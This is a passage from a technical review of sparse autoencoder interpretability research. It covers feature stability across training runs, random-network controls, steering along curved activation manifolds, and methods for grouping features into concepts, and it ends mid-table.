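Unique patches would also not depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find units that are unique, complete as a set and impossible to divide further. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, on layer 8 of GPT-2 and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

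Adding a feature from the larger SAE that had no close counterpart in the smaller one usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information entirely. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart among the 768 features of the smallest SAE. Adding a feature that did have a close counterpart usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. These features had to replace existing ones instead. Some of them resembled several features of the smaller SAE.

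Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of a large SAE to see whether its features divide further. This "meta-SAE" reconstructed 49,152 atoms from a dictionary of 2,304, using about four for each. It split an atom for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the atoms of ordinary SAEs of a similar size.

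The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, so these decompositions leave a lot out. It is also an SAE, so another run might split the Einstein atom differently. The experiment is good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations, but weaker evidence that the parts are more basic.

On a circle, no set of atoms is clearly more basic than another. An atom at 22.5 degrees is 0.92 times the atom at 0 degrees plus 0.38 times the one at 90 degrees, and the atom at 0 degrees is an equal mixture of the atoms at 22.5 and −22.5 degrees. Either set can be built from the other, and an SAE with 8 atoms and one with 32 differ only in how finely they divide the circle. The same difficulty arises without any curve, as in the Einstein example. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right for every task, and they are unsure whether indivisible units exist.

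### Tying atoms to the data

If training leaves atoms too much freedom, one remedy is to restrict where they can go. Thomas Fel and others proposed this for image models in *Archetypal SAE* (2025). In an ordinary SAE an atom can be any vector. In an archetypal SAE it has to be a weighted average of points from the data,

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_j , \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0 , \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1 ,$$

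where the $a_j$ are actual activations or the centres of clusters of activations. A relaxed version also allows each atom a small deviation from this average. Only the atoms have to be averages. The code can still add them freely, so the method differs from the landmark dictionaries discussed earlier, which can't separate concepts that occur together. With the relaxed version on top of TopK, the SAE had separate features for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws.

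The restriction stops atoms from drifting into directions that the data never occupy, where different runs could easily learn different atoms. But the atoms can still be rotated around an even circle. Every point on the circle is a data point, so a rotated set of atoms meets the restriction just as well as the original. If all runs use the same few cluster centres, their atoms will be more similar, but partly because the centres are shared. A different choice of centres could give a different set of patches that is just as consistent across runs.

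### Comparing codes instead of atoms

Bhalla and colleagues offer the most direct evidence for the view that different training runs divide the same manifold into different pieces. They compared the SAEs they had trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B using optimal transport, a method that finds the closest overall matching between two collections of points. The atoms aligned weakly, and the codes for random text aligned only slightly better, but the codes for inputs from a single manifold aligned strongly.

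For example, suppose two SAEs each have four atoms on a circle, and the second set is the first rotated by 45 degrees. The points at 50 and 80 degrees have the codes $(0.64, 0.77)$ and $(0.17, 0.98)$ on the active atoms of the first SAE, and $(1.00, 0.09)$ and $(0.82, 0.57)$ on those of the second. In both SAEs, the distance between the two codes is 0.52, the same as the distance between the points. The codes would therefore look well aligned in a comparison based on distances, even though the atoms point in different directions.

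The same example shows a weakness in the test. The distances agree because both SAEs reconstruct the same points accurately. Bhalla and colleagues similarly write in their introduction that an SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry of the activations. Strong alignment may therefore result from good reconstruction and tell us little about how the SAEs organise the concept. The researchers also chose inputs in which mainly one concept varies, which gives the codes less room to differ than random text does.

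The weak alignment of the atoms is also hard to interpret. The SAEs differ in architecture, dictionary size and sparsity as well as in their random weights, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of another training run. Bhalla and colleagues plot the similarities and describe them only as weak or strong.

### Other explanations for the instability

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAE features appear unstable because several tilings can represent the same manifold equally well. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar possibility, that different runs find different ways of "linearizing" nonlinear features, but they attribute the instability to optimisation. The SAE loss has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve, and different starting weights can lead to different optima.

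Longer training makes runs agree more, but only up to a point. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap grew with training time. In the experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Short training therefore can't be the only cause, but local optima remain possible, because a run stuck in one will stay there. The loss between solutions would distinguish local optima from rotated tilings. Two rotated tilings of an even circle are connected by a continuous path along which the loss never changes, whereas the loss has to rise before it falls again on any path between two separate local optima.

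In both studies, TopK SAEs also became less consistent as $K$ increased. When more atoms are active than an input needs, many different codes reconstruct it about equally well. Having too few active atoms can also reduce consistency, because training then favors atoms for combinations such as "blue square", and which combinations get an atom may depend on the starting weights. That doesn't seem to be the main problem in these experiments, because the SAEs with the smallest $K$ were the most consistent. Larger dictionaries also overlapped less across training runs in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, and consistency reached 0.97 in *Position* on synthetic data with a dictionary of the right size.

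Some concepts may also have no single correct level of detail. A dictionary with a limited number of features might use one for sports in one run and separate ones for rugby and football in another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that often fewer than half of all features persist across seeds, while broader clusters of related features may be more stable. Either a hierarchy of topics or a curve would produce this pattern.

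The claim that manifolds are identifiable but their pieces are not is only partly established. The alignment test is weaker evidence that manifolds are identifiable than it seems, because the researchers picked out each manifold with their prompts and no SAE had to find it. The pieces are provably not identifiable for an even circle, and plausibly not for smooth curves in general, but the seed experiments could barely detect this with a threshold of 0.7.

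A better test would compare the features that several training runs find on one known curve. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, one feature covers the range from 35 to 55 characters since the last line break. If the tiling is arbitrary, another run might have features for 28 to 46 and 41 to 62 instead, though its full set of features would still cover the whole curve. If the same ranges appeared in every run, something in the data or the model would have to determine them.

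## Do the patches reflect the model's computation or only its data?

An SAE is trained on a collection of activations, and the usual loss does not depend on what the network does with them afterwards. Suppose the activations at one layer trace a circle in a plane that no later layer uses. The circle then has no effect on the output, but training still favours covering it with patches because they improve the reconstruction. An SAE may therefore describe a shape in the data that the network doesn't use. Goodfire concedes part of this point in its article, comparing geometry to a data structure and adding that researchers also need to know which operations the network performs on it.

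Experiments that change activations give good evidence that language models use some of the curves. The evidence that they use single patches is much weaker, and SAEs produce plausible features even from untrained networks.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One had the weights from before training, one had every weight matrix replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and one kept the trained token embeddings but had random weights everywhere else. As a negative control, they ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token got a different vector every time.

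A larger language model then described 100 features from each SAE. Using only each description, it judged whether marks on a text correctly showed where the feature fires. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Budd and colleagues call this a "dead salmon" experiment, after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish.

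Random networks can give interpretable features because they preserve much of the structure in their input. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then a layer that multiplies it by a random matrix $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)\,z ,$$

which is the same sparse code with new directions. Curves survive in the same way, since a matrix typically turns a circle into an ellipse. Months already form a loop in simple word embeddings, so a random network that keeps its trained embeddings could contain a loop of months that none of its layers computed.

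But the random networks' features mostly fired on one token or a few, such as "trainers" or "tasks", whereas the trained network's features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. So a good description score doesn't show that the network computed anything interesting. The result also doesn't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim this. They mention an earlier study of chess models in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones.

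Scoring features one at a time can't show whether curved concepts remain after randomisation. Repeating the temperature prompts in a network whose embeddings are also random would be a more direct control. The tokens for 40 and 41 would then have unrelated vectors, so the temperatures should no longer form an ordered curve. If they still did, the order would have to come from the prompts or the analysis.

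Later controls had mixed results. Most of the features that reappear across training runs vanished when Gerasimov and colleagues randomised GPT-2's weights, so stability passes a test that description scores fail. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version froze the atoms at their random starting directions, and a "soft-frozen" version let them move only while their cosine similarity to those directions stayed at 0.8 or more.

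On Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones. They explained 0.79 of the variance, against 0.85 for the trained SAEs, and their average description score was 0.87, against 0.90. They scored 0.73, against 0.72, on causal editing, which tests whether an edit can change one fact, such as the country a model assigns to Paris, without changing another, such as the language it says people speak there. However, the soft-frozen atoms were not fully random, because a similarity of 0.8 lets training add a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. With fully frozen atoms, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. The experiment therefore shows that the usual tests are lenient, but it does not show that training adds nothing.

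The smooth response curves discussed earlier need a control of this kind because almost any encoder would produce them. For a point at angle $\theta$ on a circle, the score of any encoder vector is a constant plus a multiple of $\cos(\theta - \varphi)$, where $\varphi$ depends on the vector. A ReLU feature that fires on only part of the circle therefore fires on a single arc and peaks in the middle of it, whether its encoder vector is learned or random.

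### Pushing along one atom

Steering is a more direct test. Researchers change an activation while the model is running and check whether the output changes as they expect. The simplest method adds a multiple of one vector, such as an atom. If a concept's activations lie on a curved manifold, this can move the activation to a place where natural activations never occur.

The days of the week show how far off the curve a straight path can go. Put the seven days at equal angles on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line between two days lies at a distance from the centre equal to the cosine of half the angle between them:

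| Steps between the days | Angle | Distance of the midpoint from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51° | 0.90 |
| 2 | 103° | 0.62 |
| 3 | 154° | 0.22 |

The straight line from Monday to Tuesday stays close to the circle, but the line from Monday to Thursday passes through the nearly empty middle, where the activation has almost no weekday component.

Adding a single atom is worse, because it doesn't remove the day that is already there. Starting from Monday, suppose we add an atom that points at Thursday:

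| Strength added | Distance from the centre | Angle from Monday | Nearest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0° | Monday |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 64° | Tuesday |
| 1.8 | 1.00 | 129° | halfway between Wednesday and Thursday |
| 5 | 4.12 | 148° | Thursday |

No strength reaches Thursday exactly. By the time the angle is within about 6 degrees of Thursday's, the activation is four times too far out. To reach Thursday, we would also have to subtract Monday.

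It is less clear how much harm this does. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's answers depended mainly on the angle, so a wrong distance from the centre may have little effect on them.

### Steering along the curve

A Goodfire-led team compared straight and curved paths directly. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", along with similar questions about months, letters and ages. They worked at layer 28 and proceeded as follows:

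1. Average the activations of all prompts that have the same answer.
2. Fit a smooth curve through these averages, within the first 64 principal components.
3. Fit a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. This curve represents natural behaviour.
4. For each pair of answers, replace the model's activation with 50 points in turn, either along the first curve or along the straight line between the two averages.
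5. Measure how far the resulting outputs are from the curve of natural behaviour.

The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is $-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they overlap less. The "energy" of a path is the sum of these distances along it.

They also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the curve of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. They used $R^2$ to measure how closely these activations followed the activation curve, with the straight line as a baseline.

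| Task | Energy, curved path | Energy, straight path | $R^2$, recovered path | $R^2$, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The energy was on average 2.8 times lower on the curved paths. Along the curved paths, probability moved from one day to the next, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight paths, probability tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the midpoint of the straight paths, unrelated words sometimes got more probability than any single answer.

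Jumps alone would be weak evidence of damage. On the straight line from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day for only 29% of the way, compared with 67% along the circle. A model whose output depended only on the angle would therefore pass quickly through the days in between. Higher energy would be better evidence, since passing quickly through natural outputs wouldn't raise it.

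This result has two limitations. Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, and the averages group prompts by their answer, so the experiment mostly tests how the last few layers turn an answer into probabilities. The curved path also uses more information than the straight one. It passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we should expect the model to output those days along the way. A path of short straight segments through the same averages would use the same information without a smooth curve, and on the ideal circle it would never come closer than 0.90 to the centre. Bhalla and colleagues got well-ordered outputs from such segments for temperature, as described earlier. If segments work as well as the smooth curve, flat pieces are good enough for steering, provided that one moves from piece to piece.

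Other 2026 studies found a similar contrast. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model's predictions towards number distributions with a fixed spread. Steering along straight paths produced outputs far from any of these distributions, while steering along a fitted curve kept outputs much closer to them. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) used a method that doesn't need labelled averages. They report more natural paths than their baselines only on tasks with fewer possible outputs.

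These results support the claim that models use certain curves. But none of the methods steers with SAE features, so they provide little evidence about single patches. Wurgaft and colleagues also leave open whether the method works for more abstract concepts, such as refusing a request.

### SAE features against simpler methods

The best-known test of steering with single features was discouraging. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts from the feature descriptions of Gemma Scope SAEs at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. They steered the models towards a concept while the models answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so fluent text that ignores the concept scores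 0.

Prompting did best, followed by finetuning. SAE features scored below even difference-in-means, which takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds a multiple of the result to the model's activations. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, learns one vector per concept from labelled examples and was competitive with prompting and finetuning.

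Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 also push activations along a single straight direction, so that alone can't explain why SAE features did worse. The main difference is that those two methods learn from labelled examples of the concept, while the SAE approach relies on a feature's automatic description being accurate.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by choosing features more carefully. They compared where Gemma Scope features fire with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches among features that also seemed able to affect the output, and tuned the steering strength for each. SAE steering then came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a parameter-efficient form of finetuning, but stayed below prompting. The comparison favors SAEs somewhat, because it covers only features that passed a strict selection. Even so, the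 atoms were still straight directions, so much of the original gap probably came from the choice of features and strengths.

### Does curvature explain brittle steering?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with single features is often ineffective or brittle because each feature is a patch of a curved manifold, so pushing activations along it moves them off the manifold. They offer this to explain earlier results but don't compare it with other explanations. For concepts like weekdays, the geometric argument is sound and the results on curved paths make the explanation plausible. It explains the AxBench results poorly, because other straight directions worked better there and most of the concepts have no obvious scale.

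Steering can also push activations out of their natural range when they lie on a straight line rather than a curve. If temperature lay on a straight line, pushing far enough past the hottest value would still produce an unnatural activation. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of capability under strong steering as a decay that begins as activations leave their usual region, and it assumes no particular shape for that region.

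*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations lie in separate basins, and proposes that later layers pull slightly altered activations back into them. On this view, the model corrects a small push off the manifold, and steering works only once the push reaches another basin. That could make steering ineffective at low strengths and abrupt at higher ones, even without a curved manifold.

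Reconstruction error is another candidate, but it is easy to rule out. If researchers set feature $f$ to strength $\alpha$ and pass on only the SAE's reconstruction, the model loses everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Jørgensen and Hansen add the missing part back, which gives

$$\hat{x}(z_{\text{new}}) + \big(x - \hat{x}(z)\big) = x + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f .$$

The error cancels, and the only change is a multiple of one atom. Any brittleness that remains must have another cause.

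An experiment on weekdays could separate the explanations. Researchers would pick features whose response curves they had already measured, add the reconstruction error back, and move the model from one day to another in four ways: with one atom, along the straight line between the two averages, along short segments through the days in between, and along a smooth curve. They would repeat the test on a concept that lies on a nearly straight line. The explanations predict different results:

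| Explanation | What should fix the problem | Where it should be worst |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | segments or a smooth curve | days three steps apart |
| Badly chosen features | choosing features with labelled data | features with wrong descriptions |
| Reconstruction error | adding the error back | concepts that the SAE reconstructs poorly |

If curvature is the main cause, single atoms should work well on the straight concept and between neighbouring days, and worse as the days get further apart. If they fail equally everywhere, even with well-chosen features, curvature isn't the cause.

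## Can a whole concept be reassembled from its patches?

To study a concept that is spread over many atoms, researchers first have to find those atoms, and nothing in a trained SAE links them. The order of a dictionary is arbitrary, so the cold and heat features in Llama-3.1-8B could be entries 500 and 31,000 out of 32,768. Researchers can use labelled prompts, such as sentences that each give a temperature, to search for the atoms that account for the differences between activations, but this only works for concepts they already have in mind. To find other concepts, they need a measure of which atoms belong together. They have tried the angle between atoms and the pattern of when features fire.

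### Grouping atoms by angle

Engels and colleagues found the circles for days and months by angle. They expected an SAE to cover a circle with many atoms, so that each atom points in nearly the same direction as its neighbours and a chain of neighbours links the whole circle. For Mistral 7B, where each SAE has 65,536 atoms, they proceeded as follows:

1. Link each atom to the two atoms with the highest cosine similarity to it.
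2. Remove every link with a similarity below 0.5.
3. Treat each set of atoms that is still connected as a cluster.
4. Reconstruct activations from the atoms of one cluster alone, leaving out inputs on which none of them fires.
5. Apply PCA to the reconstructions and look for shapes such as circles.

On layer 8 this gave about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 atoms. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 of them by hand and found circles for the days and the months, but no other shape that was both interesting and clearly irreducible. The two circles also included related terms, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

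The threshold matters more than the number of links per atom. If the threshold is too low, all the atoms merge into one cluster, and if it is too high, every atom is left on its own. The days cluster appeared over a fairly wide range of thresholds between these extremes.

They also tested the idea on synthetic points in ten dimensions, each on one of two circles in perpendicular planes. Clustering by angle separated the atoms of the two circles exactly. This was an easy case because the planes didn't overlap and no point combined both circles.

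### Where angle misleads

The chain of neighbours breaks if a concept has too few atoms. With $N$ atoms evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of $\cos(360^\circ/N)$. For eight atoms this is 0.71, so the procedure links the whole ring, including atoms that point in opposite directions. For five atoms it is 0.31, and for the four-atom solution it is 0, so the procedure links none of them. Clustering by angle therefore works best on SAEs that divide a concept finely and fails on the most compact representations.

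Bhalla and colleagues make a similar objection. If a few atoms span the space that contains a manifold, they may be nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value, so cosine similarity can't distinguish two perpendicular atoms for one concept from two unrelated atoms. If the atoms tile the manifold instead, those for distant parts may point in very different directions, and even those for adjacent patches may not be similar.

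Grouping atoms by angle can also link atoms that don't lie on a curve. If two subcategories have absorbed their parent's direction, as in the hierarchies described earlier, and all the directions have equal length, their atoms have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5, which is high enough to keep them linked.

But the directions of atoms are somewhat related to how the features fire. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They grouped features by how they fired together in blocks of 256 tokens, without using the atoms' directions. When they made two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. When they made three, the English group split roughly into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. They call these groups "lobes", by analogy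 with the brain.

The atoms of a lobe also tended to point in similar directions. The agreement between lobes and clusters of atoms based on angle was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. This rules out chance, but the agreement could still be weak.

At a smaller scale, Li and colleagues searched for groups of four atoms that form parallelograms, as "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" are supposed to, and at first found mostly noise. They then examined the model's activations for pairs of words and found that irrelevant differences, such as word length, hid the pattern. Removing these differences made it much clearer. At the largest scale, the whole cloud of atoms is stretched more in some directions than in others, most strongly in the middle layers.

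Lobes are much too coarse to pick out a concept such as temperature, since each contains thousands of features. The 256-token window also counts features as occurring together when they fire on different tokens. Features for Monday and Thursday may never fire on the same token, but a timetable would activate both within one window.

### Grouping features by when they fire

Bhalla and colleagues group features by their firing on individual activations. Their method has four steps.

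**This step reduces the codes to on or off.** For each activation, $s_i = +1$ if feature $i$ fires and $s_i = -1$ if it doesn't, which discards how strongly each feature fires.

**Fit an Ising model.** The model gives each pattern of firing the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big),$$

where $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires overall and $J_{ij}$ is the coupling between features $i$ and $j$. Fitting this distribution directly would require a sum over every possible pattern, so they use an approximation that predicts each feature from all the others. According to the model,

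$$\log \frac{P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{the rest})}{P(s_i = -1 \mid \text{the rest})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j \ne i} J_{ij}\, s_j .$$

Switching feature $j$ on therefore adds $4J_{ij}$ to the log-odds that feature $i$ fires. A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A penalty on the couplings keeps most of them small or at zero.

The features form a network in which the link between features $i$ and $j$ has weight $|J_{ij}|$. The weights use the absolute value because features that exclude each other may also belong to the same concept. The Louvain algorithm then divides the network into communities, which are groups with more link weight inside them than expected from their members' total link weights.

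Running PCA on each community's codes checks their dimension. If a few components account for most of the variance and the rest for very little, the community is a candidate manifold.

Couplings are preferable to plain correlations because they measure direct dependence. Suppose a "winter" feature makes both a "snow" feature and a "heating bills" feature more likely to fire. If both couplings to "winter" are 1 and all three features fire half of the time, "snow" and "heating bills" have a correlation of 0.58. But the coupling between them is zero, because once we know whether "winter" fired, knowing whether "snow" fired doesn't help predict "heating bills". Couplings can only account for a shared cause that has its own feature. If the SAE has no feature for winter, the other two will appear to depend on each other directly.

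The theorem behind this reading assumes that every pattern of firing has positive probability, which is false for a TopK SAE. If exactly $K$ features always fire, the rest of the code determines whether any given feature is on. The couplings then partly reflect this constraint. Bhalla and colleagues used a BatchTopK SAE for their main experiment on Llama, where the constraint is looser because the number of active features varies between tokens.

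The last step also has a weakness. If eight features cover a circle and only one fires at a time, their codes lie along eight separate axes, and PCA finds seven components of equal size, even though the atoms span only a plane. A check on the codes could therefore reject a valid circle that a check on the reconstructions would accept.

### What the signs of the couplings mean

Suppose three features, A, B and C, represent a temperature curve. The table lists which of them fire in each part of the curve under capture, shattering and dilution.

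| | Capture | Shattering | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | A, B, C | A | A, B |
| Mild | A, B, C | B | B |
| Hot | A, B, C | C | B, C |
| No temperature in the text | none | none | none |
| Sign of A–B coupling | + | − | + |
| Sign of B–C coupling | + | − | + |
| Sign of A–C coupling | + | − | − |
| Average sign | 1 | −1 | 0.33 |

Under capture, all three features fire whenever the text mentions a temperature, so when one fires, the other two are more likely to fire. This correlation appears only if the data also includes texts without temperatures, because on temperature prompts alone the three features would always be on. Under shattering, B and C do not fire when A does, so every coupling is negative. Under dilution, couplings are positive between features with overlapping ranges and negative between features with distant ranges.

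Couplings don't show whether a group is a curve or a hierarchy. In the dilution column, B could be a general "weather" feature with "cold" and "heat" as subcategories. The shattering column would fit any list of mutually exclusive categories.

Negative couplings are also hard to detect for rare features. In an SAE with 32,768 features and 64 active per token, the average feature fires on one token in 512. Two independent features that each fire this often fire together on only about one token in 262,000. So if two features never fire together in 100,000 tokens, we can't tell whether they exclude each other or are independent. Telling these apart would take millions of tokens, and far more for rarer features. Features for unrelated words can also exclude each other, since each position holds only one token.

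*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) avoids the problem of rare firing when it applies the same kind of model to attention heads. It counts a head as on when its signal is above that head's median, so every head is on for half of the examples. Most SAE features can't be split evenly this way because their median strength is zero.

A simpler method is worse at linking features that exclude each other. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) links SAE features by normalised mutual information, which measures how much the firing of one feature reveals about the firing of another. It keeps the top 1% of pairs and finds 814 communities of at least four features. Two features that always fire together score 1, while two that each fire on 1% of samples, but never together, score about 0.002. The method suits the paper's purpose of sorting training data, but it would probably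 miss most shattered manifolds.

### Five measures compared

To choose a similarity measure for real models, Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, days and temperature in Llama-3.1-8B. They compared every pair of features using five measures, looking for one that gave high similarity within each concept and low similarity between concepts.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
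|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | directions of the atoms | did not separate the concepts |
| Pearson correlation | strengths of the features | did not separate the concepts |
| Pointwise mutual information | joint firing against chance | not singled out |
| Conditional co-activation | how often one fires when the other does | among the two clearest |
| Ising coupling | direct dependence in firing | among the two clearest |

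They conclude that membership of a manifold depends on which atoms fire together, not on the directions they point in. There is little evidence for this. Nine features give only 36 pairs, nine of them within a concept. Separating nine hand-picked features is also much easier than finding three related ones among 32,768. Conditional co-activation did about as well as the Ising model, so the comparison doesn't show that the added complexity helps.

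The choice of features may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If Bhalla and colleagues used the same greedy selection as in their capture test, each new atom was chosen to explain variance that the earlier atoms had left unexplained. On a circle with eight atoms, the second choice would be perpendicular to the first, even though closer neighbours were available. The selection would then remove the similarity that the cosine measure detects. Engels and colleagues found weekdays using cosine similarity, but in other models and with all the atoms in the dictionary. They suggest using whichever is higher, the cosine similarity or a measure of how often two features fire together.

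Bhalla and colleagues plotted the shape of a known group of three features in three ways: the strengths of the features, the reconstructions from those features alone, and the original activations projected onto the space that the three atoms span. The projection gave the most faithful picture, as one would expect, because it doesn't use the SAE's code. If eight atoms lie on a circle, three of them would reconstruct only part of it, but projecting the activations onto the plane of those three returns the whole circle. The atoms in such a plot locate the right subspace, but the shape comes from the model's activations, so a complete circle isn't evidence that the patches fit together into one.

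### Known concepts and a new one

Bhalla and colleagues then ran the Ising method on a BatchTopK SAE for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 features and 64 active on average. Temperature, colours and political bias, three of the nine concepts they had studied with labelled prompts, each emerged as a separate community with a coherent shape. They don't report how many of the other six the method missed, or how many communities had no clear meaning. In the synthetic benchmark, where the right answer is known, the recovered groups reproduced the shapes of all eight types of manifold.

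The method also found a community that nobody had looked for. It concerns uncertainty in scientific text, and position along it reflects the degree of measurement error or imprecision. Bhalla and colleagues reasonably present it as an example of how the method can generate hypotheses. No labelled data exist to check the community against, and researchers who look through many communities will tend to notice the ones that form tidy pictures.

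One could test the proposed manifold with new sentences that differ only in the stated error, from "accurate to within 0.1%" to "accurate to within 50%". The finding would be much stronger if the activations moved along the manifold in order of the stated error, and if editing the activations to move them along it changed how confidently the model continued the text. These results would not rule out the possibility that the manifold is a straight line.

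The method is least reliable under dilution, which Bhalla and colleagues report for Llama. The mixed couplings make the communities harder to separate, so the method relies more on the final check for low dimension.

Features that serve several concepts cause a separate problem, because the Louvain algorithm puts each feature in exactly one community. A feature for the last digit of a year might also fire on street numbers. If the algorithm assigns it to the years, the street-number community will be missing that feature. The feature's couplings to both groups may also cause the algorithm to merge them.

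Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping "a workaround, not a solution", because the groups can only be as good as the features the SAE has learned. Goodfire also doubts that grouping features after training is the most efficient approach, and is working on architectures designed to find manifolds directly.

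## Do methods built on regions or subspaces do better?

Several teams have built larger units into training instead of grouping atoms afterward. Mixtures of factor analyzers divide activation space into regions, each with its own small subspace. Block-sparse featurizers and subspace-aware SAEs add up contributions as an ordinary SAE does, but they switch atoms on and off in groups. These methods can keep more of a curved concept in one unit, though they often reconstruct activations somewhat less accurately. Mixtures also work less well on sentences that involve several concepts at once, because they assign each activation to a single region.

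### A centre and a local subspace

A mixture of factor analyzers makes the patch explicit. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, assume that activations come from $K$ regions. Their model picks region $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then produces

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the $R$ columns of $W_k$ span its local subspace, $z$ is a vector of $R$ normally distributed coordinates, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Each region is a cloud of points stretched along $R$ directions, much like one piece of local PCA.

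Training starts from the centres that $k$-means finds and adjusts everything to make the observed activations as probable as possible. For a new activation, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each region produced it:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)}, \qquad C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi ,$$

where $\Psi$ is the variance of the noise. These probabilities add up to 1 and serve as weights when the model combines the regions' reconstructions.

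Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million activations per mixture. The mixtures had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, and all used $R = 10$. The largest store about 352,000 vectors, roughly ten times as many as an SAE with 32,768 atoms. But they describe each activation with one region and ten numbers, while the SAEs discussed earlier use 64 or more.

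Some regions are narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others are broad, such as one for film and television genres. Moving an activation towards the centre of the "National" region makes words like "Museum" and "Association" more likely, while moving it along separate local directions makes sports leagues or political bodies more likely. Increasing the number of regions made most of them narrow in Gemma, but most in Llama stayed broad even with 32,000 regions.

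One concept still often covers several regions. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the mixtures of 8,000 regions and asked a language model whether each region's three nearest neighbours had the same theme as the region. At least one neighbour did for 61% of the regions, and all three did for 20%. For example, happiness and surprise have separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Someone studying emotions would have to combine these regions, but could easily look for them using the distances between centres.

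They also measured how much of each reconstruction people could interpret, weighting every part by its length. The share was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for public SAEs. This comparison favours the mixtures because they have only two parts to judge, the centre and the local offset. The centre also includes whatever all activations have in common. An SAE puts that into its decoder offset, which the score leaves out.

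### Finding and changing variables

A benchmark called MIB tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries one variable. Researchers edit that part and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. RAVEL, one of its tasks, concerns facts about places, such as their continent. Another, MCQA, concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Shafran and colleagues report these accuracies in percent:

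| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
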